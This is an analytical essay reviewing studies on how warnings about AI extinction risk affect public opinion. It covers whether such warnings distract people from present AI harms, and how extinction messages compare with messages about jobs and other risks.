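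A less discouraging explanation is that the arguments were hard to absorb. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents them as short lists of abstract premises. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours, and AI will therefore dominate humans. Unlike most news stories, these lists have no characters or incidents. The arguments that raised estimates most were about people using AI to pursue their own values at others' expense, AI speeding up the development of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control, but this ranking is very uncertain because there were only about 45 people per argument.

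The least effective argument was an appeal to expert opinion. In it, participants read that experts often put the chance of such a disaster at up to about 5%, but the participants' own average before reading anything was 24%. For many of them, the experts' figure was a reason to worry less. The CAIS statement lists expert signatories without giving a probability, so this result is weak evidence about whether their endorsement persuades people.

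AI Impacts also found that the form of the question affected the answers. People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included options for less than 1% and for 1–5%. These effects make it hard to tell whether a shift of one or two points reflects a change of mind.

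### A longer argument for a willing audience

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied gave people far more time with the argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions for another 13. The average estimate of the danger rose by about six points, as described in the first section.

The effect depended strongly on how much people said they already knew. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to move up.

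Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the minds of newcomers. That is plausible, but they asked people how much they already knew only after the event, and someone who had just found the argument new and alarming might have decided in hindsight that they had known little about it. Kestin and Soares also found that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident in them, which they take as evidence that people really updated their beliefs. Social pressure could have produced the same pattern, since an audience that has just heard a confident speaker may copy the speaker's confidence as well as the conclusion.

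The audience was unusually receptive. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Total agreement had little room to rise, and it reached 96%. Strong agreement had more room and rose from 73% to 85%. This may be a good sign for organisers who want to turn mild supporters into strong ones, but it is weak evidence of how sceptics would react.

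### Why 79% is not a persuasion effect

The study with the highest success rate also has the weakest design. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether the text had affected their concern. Of these, 79% said they were more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% said they were less concerned. 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific.

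Wilson had no control group and did not measure anyone's views beforehand. Many participants may therefore have reported how worried they already were rather than any change, which is the problem Graham and Coppock identified. The answer options may have encouraged this, because three of the five described an increase in concern and only one described a decrease. The friends and family who took part may also have wanted to be kind.

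The measured effect of a warning can depend heavily on the survey question. In Wilson's test, 80% of people who read a text about experts' fears said they were more concerned. AI Impacts' test asked for an estimate before and after reading, and expert opinion was the least effective of its eleven arguments. The two texts differed, and Wilson's also described the pause letter and its famous signatories, but that can hardly explain such a large contrast.

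Wilson calls it a definitive finding that short texts can increase concern, citing an effect size of 0.228, which he describes as moderate. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would be close to zero whether all four had worked equally well or none had worked at all. The differences between the texts were also too small to distinguish from chance. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, so it would be a reasonable choice for a larger test.

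### Did any of these warnings backfire?

None of these studies found that a message backfired. Among the extinction tests, only Roniger's could have shown this, because it alone had a no-message control group. Her result is useful evidence, but it comes from three articles by one writer.

In its first, small round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument. One was that elephants are much smarter than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. After reading both sides, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them, and 12 did not change them. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 21 to seven would happen about one time in 80. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, when AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, so the counterarguments probably caused the earlier drop. At Harvard, estimates rose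 even though Kestin also raised objections, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. Warnings in the news usually meet with criticism too, so tests that present only one side may overstate how well warnings work.

The other signs of a negative reaction are small. Support for a laboratory pause fell in one of the Observatory's Fox News surveys, but the survey had only 50 participants, so a few changed answers could produce the drop. Roniger's fear article seemed less credible than her other articles, which could mean that frightening messages reduce trust in the people who write them. But she measured only trust in the article, so her study doesn't show whether the 2023 signatories lost credibility.

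These studies also didn't measure whether the effects lasted. Roniger's fear article raised the share of people who considered the risk extremely high by seven percentage points. If that effect faded as quickly as the typical effect in Coppock's review, the increase would shrink to between two and four points after ten days, or roughly seven to eleven people in a group of 300.

A warning could succeed on all these measures and still do harm by making people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

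## Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

The distraction argument, which holds that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, was one of the first objections to the CAIS statement. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called such warnings "self-serving hype". Baker said that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data.

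In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain more fully how extinction warnings might distract people from present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders pay for whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on the same issue. Making extinction a global priority would therefore, they argue, take time and money from problems such as privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They object to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

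People's attention is limited, but extinction warnings don't necessarily draw it away from present harms. The extra attention to extinction could come from topics such as sport or tax policy, and people who start reading about AI because of one danger may learn about others. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that discussing rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about which effect is larger.

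Some critics also question the companies' motives. Alex Hanna, also of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate laboratories use talk of extinction to misdirect regulators. Bender repeated the argument in May 2026, in remarks to the BBC that the University of Washington reposted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She accused companies of directing attention elsewhere, "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Whether the warnings distract people is a separate question from why companies give them, because even a sincere warning could distract people and a cynical one could fail to.

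The distraction argument comes in three versions, each of which could be true without the others:

- **Individual minds:** someone who hears about extinction becomes less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
- **Media coverage:** stories about extinction take space that editors would have given to present harms.
- **Policymakers' agendas:** officials and legislators spend time on extinction that they would have spent on present harms.

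### Three experiments on individual minds

Hoes and Gilardi tested the first version. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They found all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Each study had four groups. Three read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One of these groups read about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

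Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures. All three measure belief, although Hoes and Gilardi describe the results as concern.

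The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. For these effects the article gives P values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result, so the intervals are approximations worked back from them. For example, an effect of 0.11 with a P value of 0.45 is about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.146, and the 95% interval is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

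| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.08 to +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | +0.08 to +0.42 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | +0.01 to +0.61 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 | 0.00 |
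| Present harms: capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.67 |

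(Where the original P value rounds to 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with it.)

The last column shows P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. After the adjustment, three of the ten results stay below 5%, and all three are increases. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks in both studies that measured this. In Study 1 they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating.

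Only one result favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, participants' ratings of how significant the impact of present harms would be fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Distraction seems most plausible on this measure, since a biased hiring tool may look minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. The fall did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in Study 3.

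The two results differ by more than chance would easily explain. Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate one present harm picked at random, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them, and either difference might have contributed. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. The paper's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract", but its text reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do, which is all the estimates support. A large immediate effect on individuals looks unlikely, but a small effect on how serious they think present harms are is still possible.

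### Why greater concern about present harms doesn't mean the warning failed

Hoes and Gilardi's other main finding was that people consistently rated present harms above existential risks. In Study 3, even people who had just read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, and rated those harms as more likely. The University of Zurich put this finding in the headline of its press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

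This finding compares people's concern about two dangers, not readers of an extinction message with a control group, so it isn't a reason for campaigners to drop extinction and talk about jobs. In an invented example, a control group rates existential risks at 2.5 out of 5 and present harms at 3.8, while readers of an extinction message rate them at 2.8 and 3.8. The message has raised concern about existential risks without lowering concern about present harms, even though present harms still rate well above them.

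A well-informed person might also give this ranking. AI already produces misinformation and biased decisions, so those outcomes are close to certain within ten years, while even people who fear extinction may think it improbable. People can want protection against extinction even if they think it is less likely than these other harms.

People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and benefits. These ratings are hard to take literally because some of the outcomes are catastrophic for humanity. Perhaps participants gave a high score to anything that sounded serious, in which case the scale could not measure how much worse they thought one outcome was than another.

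### The critics' best reply

A defender of the distraction argument could accept all of these results and say that the experiments didn't test how people divide their limited attention. The argument is about what people think of unprompted, but the survey asked everyone about present harms. If a participant forgot about biased algorithms while reading about extinction, the next question would have reminded them. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas limited time and money force people to choose which dangers to read about or donate to.

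In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected some answers closer to real priorities, including rankings of outcomes and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based the article's test of distraction on the three ratings. Forced rankings such as the one Trippenbach and colleagues used can't settle the question either, because one theme can rise only if another falls. A better test would be to ask people, weeks later, an open question about what the government should do about AI, and count how many mention a present harm.

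The exposure was also brief. Participants saw five headlines once and answered the questions in the same survey. Like any experiment run since 2023, these experiments can't detect distraction that the original warnings had already caused, because the control group had lived through those warnings too.

No independent replication of the experiments or formal comment in the journal appears to have been published by December 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as humanlike, gives one of the more careful responses. It accepts that the findings weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the findings with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing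 AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Hoes claims little more than this. In the university's press release, she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### Did extinction crowd other harms out of the news?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose work Nieman Lab has described, argues that some journalism plays up extinction, diverting attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental damage AI causes. If extinction had come to dominate AI news, it should make up a large share of stories about AI's harms.

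Extinction warnings do not distract people from present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported a harm or risk of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
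| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

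A second study by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined news coverage in six countries and used different categories. In the United States, 37% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31% covered misuse. Another 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both ordinary unreliability and extinction. Within that category, left-leaning outlets mostly covered chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets mostly covered catastrophe and loss of control.

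These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news over the whole period. But the period begins more than a year before the pause letter, so the average could hide a surge in the spring of 2023. The researchers could collect only articles that were free to read, and they used an OpenAI model to sort them. In a check of the 27-country study, the model put about 15% of the sample in a clearly wrong category.

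More importantly, extinction's share of coverage can't show whether it displaced stories on present harms. A newspaper might run ten stories a week on present harms before the warnings, then twelve on present harms and three on extinction afterwards. Extinction would have a fifth of the coverage, even though present harms had gained two stories. The warnings would still have displaced some stories on present harms if the paper would otherwise have run more than twelve.

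To test whether extinction warnings displace coverage of present harms, researchers could count stories around days when extinction news arrived for reasons unrelated to those harms. The release of the CAIS statement is a good candidate because the Center for AI Safety chose the date. Researchers could compare outlets that covered it heavily with similar outlets that hardly did, and check whether the number of stories about bias or jobs fell in the first group over the following weeks. A stronger test would have a group of newsrooms run a prepared series on extinction in randomly chosen weeks, which would separate the effect of the series from everything else happening in AI.

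### Did it crowd them off the policy agenda?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and judge it largely unsupported. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

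These examples show that governments can work on both kinds of danger at once, but the extinction warnings may still have drawn some attention away from present harms. Without the warnings, the executive order might have gone further on bias. The California veto also gives critics some support, because legislators spent time on a bill about catastrophe that never became law, and they might have spent that time on something else.

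Evidence from the American states is harder for critics to explain. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks raised in state AI committees' reports with those raised in research on how people interact with computers. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the committee reports, and misinformation in 44%. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, although 48% of the research did. In these reports, at least, that risk did not take space from present harms. State committees may be a poor guide to national governments, though. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, but they defend that choice by arguing that international meetings suit global problems.

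Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge some real trade-offs. Cleaning bias and abuse out of training data may help with present harms but do little against extinction, so regulators might choose different rules depending on which danger persuaded them. Richards and colleagues give an example of a conflict between policies that would remain even if attention were unlimited. Restricting the open release of AI models might make sense as a guard against a system beyond human control, but it could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

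To test the agenda version, researchers would need to measure how legislators spend their time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) coded 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, a few lines at a time. The same method could show how many minutes went to each danger. But hearings held after the warnings can't show what senators would have discussed without them, so researchers would also need a comparison, such as committees in other legislatures that heard little about extinction.

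An experiment could test more cleanly whether extinction warnings distract legislators from present harms. Researchers could offer a briefing on AI to several hundred legislative offices, include extinction for a random half, and then track the bills, hearing questions and staff hours that each office gave to present harms over the next year. If the distraction argument is right, the offices that heard about extinction would do less about bias and jobs than the others. If extinction draws people into the subject, those offices would do more.

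## Which message wins when extinction competes with other risks?

A campaign that can pay for only one advertisement needs to know whether another message would persuade people better than an extinction warning. Trippenbach and colleagues designed their October 2025 message test to help with that choice. They worked at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, and their stated aim is to mobilize the public. They hope a movement about everyday harms will win rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits.

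### Jobs first, extinction last

The team wrote three messages on each of its six themes, all of similar length. One mental-health message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The team then averaged the scores by theme.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Close behind, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over, women |
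| Weapons of mass destruction | Middle | Trump voters, the oldest participants |
| Inequality | Lower half | Ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | Lower half | Ages 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Last | Ages 18–24 (fourth of six) |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among 18–24-year-olds. That exception fits YouGov's finding that younger adults were more concerned than older ones about AI ending humanity, but it probably rests on few people. If 18–24-year-olds made up the same share of the 1,063 participants as of American adults, about 12%, there were only about 130 of them.

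The team wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but participants picked the messages they found most and least compelling. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the most compelling theme, might therefore be a poor way to get people to sign a petition.

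### Why some theme had to come last

With 18 messages in the test and 15 screens of four messages for each participant, each message appeared on average

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person, and 3.33 × 1,063 ≈ 3,540 times in total

Trippenbach and colleagues don't set out their scoring formula, but they take a score of zero to mean that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often. That fits the simplest way to score a MaxDiff test:

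score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

As an invented example, suppose a message was shown 3,540 times, and people picked it as best 600 times and as worst 1,200 times. Its score would be (600 − 1,200) / 3,540 ≈ −0.17, which would probably put it near the bottom. People would still have preferred it to the three other messages shown with it about one time in six.

On each of the test's 15,945 screens, people picked one best message and one worst. Best picks raise a message's score and worst picks lower it by the same amount, so the 18 scores must average zero if every message appeared equally often. Because the scores are relative, some theme has to come last even if people like all of them.

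A standard model of such choices makes the same point more generally. It gives each message an appeal, u, and puts the chance that someone picks message 1 from a screen of four at

e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + e^u₃ + e^u₄)

If all four messages became more appealing by the same amount, c, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow by a factor of e^c, and the chance would stay the same. So even if appeal tracked persuasion perfectly, the test could not distinguish between two cases with the same four-point gap. In one, jobs messages raise support for regulation by nine points and extinction messages raise it by five. In the other, jobs messages raise it by two points and extinction messages lower it by two.

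The choice of messages also affects the ranking. Without the therapist message, which scored very badly, the mental-health theme would have averaged about zero. In a theme of three messages where two score zero, a third at −0.30 lowers the average to −0.10. Because one message can change a theme's average this much, three messages are a weak basis for judging extinction warnings in general. The team concludes that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, such as telling a story or citing a consensus, but acknowledges that it could test only a few of the many possible messages.

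### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues first use terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people cope with knowing they will die, to explain why extinction messages did poorly. According to the theory, people reminded of death cling to their existing worldview, protect their self-esteem, and may play down or reject the information that reminded them. The team expects a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then provoke this defensive reaction.

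The research they cite comes from other fields, such as cancer care and advertising, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Their own results fit the theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind about as readily as extinction does, but messages about them ranked in the middle. Some of the children theme's force also comes from deaths. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after forming close attachments to chatbots. A defender of the theory could reply that the death of someone else's child doesn't remind people of their own mortality in the same way, but that wouldn't explain the result for weapons.

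Nuclear war is another awkward case for the idea that reminders of death make people shut out a warning. The team lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the films that mobilized the public. They anticipate the objection that nuclear war was as abstract as an AI takeover, and answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but if reminders of death had that effect, those memories should have made the film less effective.

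Evidence from outside the ranking also gives the theory little support. Roniger's fear article reduced the share of readers who dismissed the danger. Kestin and Soares studied a Harvard event about a book with the same title as the team's example, and newcomers' views there moved towards the warning. However, people who avoid the subject of death are unlikely to have attended.

A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, found that people considered preventing human extinction a priority that deserved far more of society's resources. Yet the median American participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. These people seem willing to think about the end of humanity. Someone who considers it unlikely could easily find a warning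 about jobs more pressing, even if they aren't defending themselves against thoughts of death.

### Exponential growth and personal experience

Another part of the explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth by repeated multiplication. Something that doubles every six months doubles ten times in five years, growing about a thousandfold. Someone who expects each half-year to add the same amount as the first would predict only elevenfold growth. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic.

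The bias is well established and may partly explain why some people who rejected the CAIS statement objected that AI was not a threat yet. It is a less convincing explanation of why extinction messages lost to messages about jobs. Readers of a short message don't have to extrapolate a curve, and widespread unemployment from AI would also depend partly on rapid progress. The team could test the idea by giving participants a few growth problems and checking whether those who solved them found the extinction messages more compelling.

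The remaining explanation is that people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The team calls this the self-reference effect, but that term refers to people's tendency to remember information better when they have connected it to themselves. It doesn't imply that they care only about dangers they have encountered. In a survey described below, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effect on society than its effect on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

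People seem to respond to concrete examples, even ones outside their own experience. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test of stories about AI harms, most of them taken from the news. The most compelling was a hypothetical future story about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, though few readers can have had any experience of nerve agents. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the firm planned to move straight from everyday worries to catastrophic ones, but unexpectedly needed a real incident to make catastrophe plausible. The incident it used had happened to two technology companies, not to anyone in the focus groups. Lack of a concrete case therefore looks like a better explanation than lack of personal experience, and campaigners can supply a concrete case while still talking about catastrophe.

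The team also draws on Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the CAIS statement and Britain's AI summit in November 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported Raine's death. This is good evidence that a single tragedy can make people look up regulation, but it doesn't show why, because the case also involved a lawsuit against a named company, which gave readers an obvious target for new rules. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. The team treats this as incidental, but it is at least consistent with their hope that interest in a present harm might spread to larger ones.

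### Where AI ranks among the world's problems

The recommendation to talk about jobs and children is also based on the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The team therefore suggests linking AI to problems that people already care about.

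Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people are also concerned about losing control of AI. If that is right, loss of control worries people roughly as much as jobs do when they can name as many worries as they like, and a large gap appears only when they have to choose. The figure is in some doubt, however, because *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, attributes a figure of 36% to the Seismic Foundation, down from 67% two years earlier. Loss of control is also a broader danger than extinction.

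AI's low place on the list may already be out of date. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so comparing them can't show that concern has risen. In Sweden, the think tank Futurion (2026) found that people still named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems, but expected AI to make both worse. This supports the idea that AI can seem more important because of its connection to older worries.

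Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompts, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

### Other rankings have other winners

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better decision-making, also surveyed Americans in October 2025. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how 403 people rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. Superintelligence, the item closest to extinction, ranked thirteenth. It meant AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully.

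Participants in this study rated each concern separately, so the results show how worried they were about each one, which a forced choice would hide. Although superintelligence ranked thirteenth, participants were still moderately worried about it. Its average rating was above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as it was for every item except the possible suffering of AI systems. The exact rank means little because the estimates for many neighbouring items overlapped. People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between items, which is hard to reconcile with a public divided between people who care about jobs and people who care about superintelligence.

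Relationships with AI came fifteenth, which is low for a topic that the Seismic Foundation found worried so many people. But the list had no item on harm to children, so it can't be used to check the children theme's high score.

Travis M. also randomly assigned about half the participants to read longer descriptions with examples. The one on superintelligence ended with the possibility of "the end of all life on earth". Across all 16 items, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from zero. He concludes that detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern. The study had only about 200 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. Everyone read at least a short definition, so the study doesn't show how a warning compares with no warning.

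A British trial by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the project's funding appeal, describes a plan to randomly assign people to messages about different harms and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the March 2026 trial had 3,467 participants. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and harm to relationships 38, while human extinction scored lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

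This is the best evidence so far that extinction is a weak call to action, since it came from random assignment and not from asking people to compare messages. The scores need careful reading, however. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the best message, in which case 14 would not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total does not reveal which messages produced the signatures. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original plan, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on a difference in signing between two groups would be about

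1.96 × √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 430) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points, so only large differences between messages would show up.

The essay finds the same pattern in real protests. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is easier than joining a march, and a town can refuse a data centre much more easily than marchers can stop the AI industry. The march's turnout also doesn't measure the appeal of the extinction message alone, because the crowd included illustrators worried about their work and people angry about data centres' use of water, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

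Social Change Lab's research also produced a different winner when it measured which issues make the public see AI as a threat. Transformer reports that autonomous weapons were the most likely to do so.

| Study | What it measured | Winner | Jobs | Extinction or nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | Jobs | 1st of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| Travis M. | Concern, rated 0–4 | Misinformation | 4th of 16 | 13th of 16 |
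| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act | Environmental harm | 58 out of 100 | 14 out of 100 (last) |

Extinction did badly in all three studies, which covered two countries and used three methods, so MaxDiff alone is unlikely to explain its low rank. The evidence that jobs messages do best is much weaker. A different theme came first in each study, partly because each study offered a different list. The team's six themes did not include misinformation or the environment, which came first in the other two studies.

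### From appeal to persuasion

People can find a message compelling because they already agree with it. Someone who has worried about layoffs for a year may well pick a jobs message, but it has little room to change their views. An extinction warning may seem far-fetched to the same person and still raise their estimate of the danger. Something like this happened in Roniger's experiment, where readers found the fear article less credible than the hope article but came away seeing more risk.

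Appeal matters more outside a survey, where nobody pays people to read to the end. Suppose 30% of viewers watch a jobs advertisement and it moves them by three points, while only 10% watch an extinction advertisement that moves them by six. Across the whole audience, the average effects are

0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points for jobs, and 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 points for extinction

The jobs advertisement would help the campaign more, even though the extinction advertisement was twice as persuasive to those who watched it. Ranking messages by appeal is a reasonable first guide to which one people would stop to watch, but testing what they actually watch would be better.

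A survey experiment with a jobs message, an extinction message and a control group could show which message persuades more. Suppose 60% of the control group supports a policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect, about the size of a typical one, each group would need roughly

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² ≈ 2,350 people

A test with three groups would need about 7,000 people, nearly seven times as many as the MaxDiff test used. The cost helps explain why campaigners settle for rankings.

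Such an experiment should also ask about several policies, because a message can win support for the wrong one. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that their own strategy, a campaign about everyday harms, could lead only to measures such as age restrictions on chatbots, which might calm the public without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

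## Do job-loss messages move opinion and votes?

Jobs came first in the forced-choice test. In randomized experiments, the persuasive effect of messages about jobs depends heavily on whether researchers measure worry, policy support or votes.

### Wide worry, low priority

Polls seem to support the advice to talk about jobs. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people on 11 March 2026. Its slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, report that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, while 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year.

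Even the lower figure is probably inflated, because only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year for any reason, which would include AI. YouGov's questions about extinction produced the same inconsistency.

AI also ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, cites this low ranking to argue that Americans were still far from a real backlash, meaning demands for concrete, punitive policies.

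When the firm asked what the government's priority should be, 58% chose help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 20% chose incentives for American companies to outcompete the rest of the world. Trump voters also preferred helping workers, by 50% to 24%. But the option to help workers mentioned limits on tech companies' profits, and the option to compete mentioned companies profiting as they eliminated American jobs. Someone who wanted to stay ahead of China but disliked tech companies had no good answer, so the result doesn't show that a jobs frame beats a national-security frame.

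### Videos that won support for Democrats

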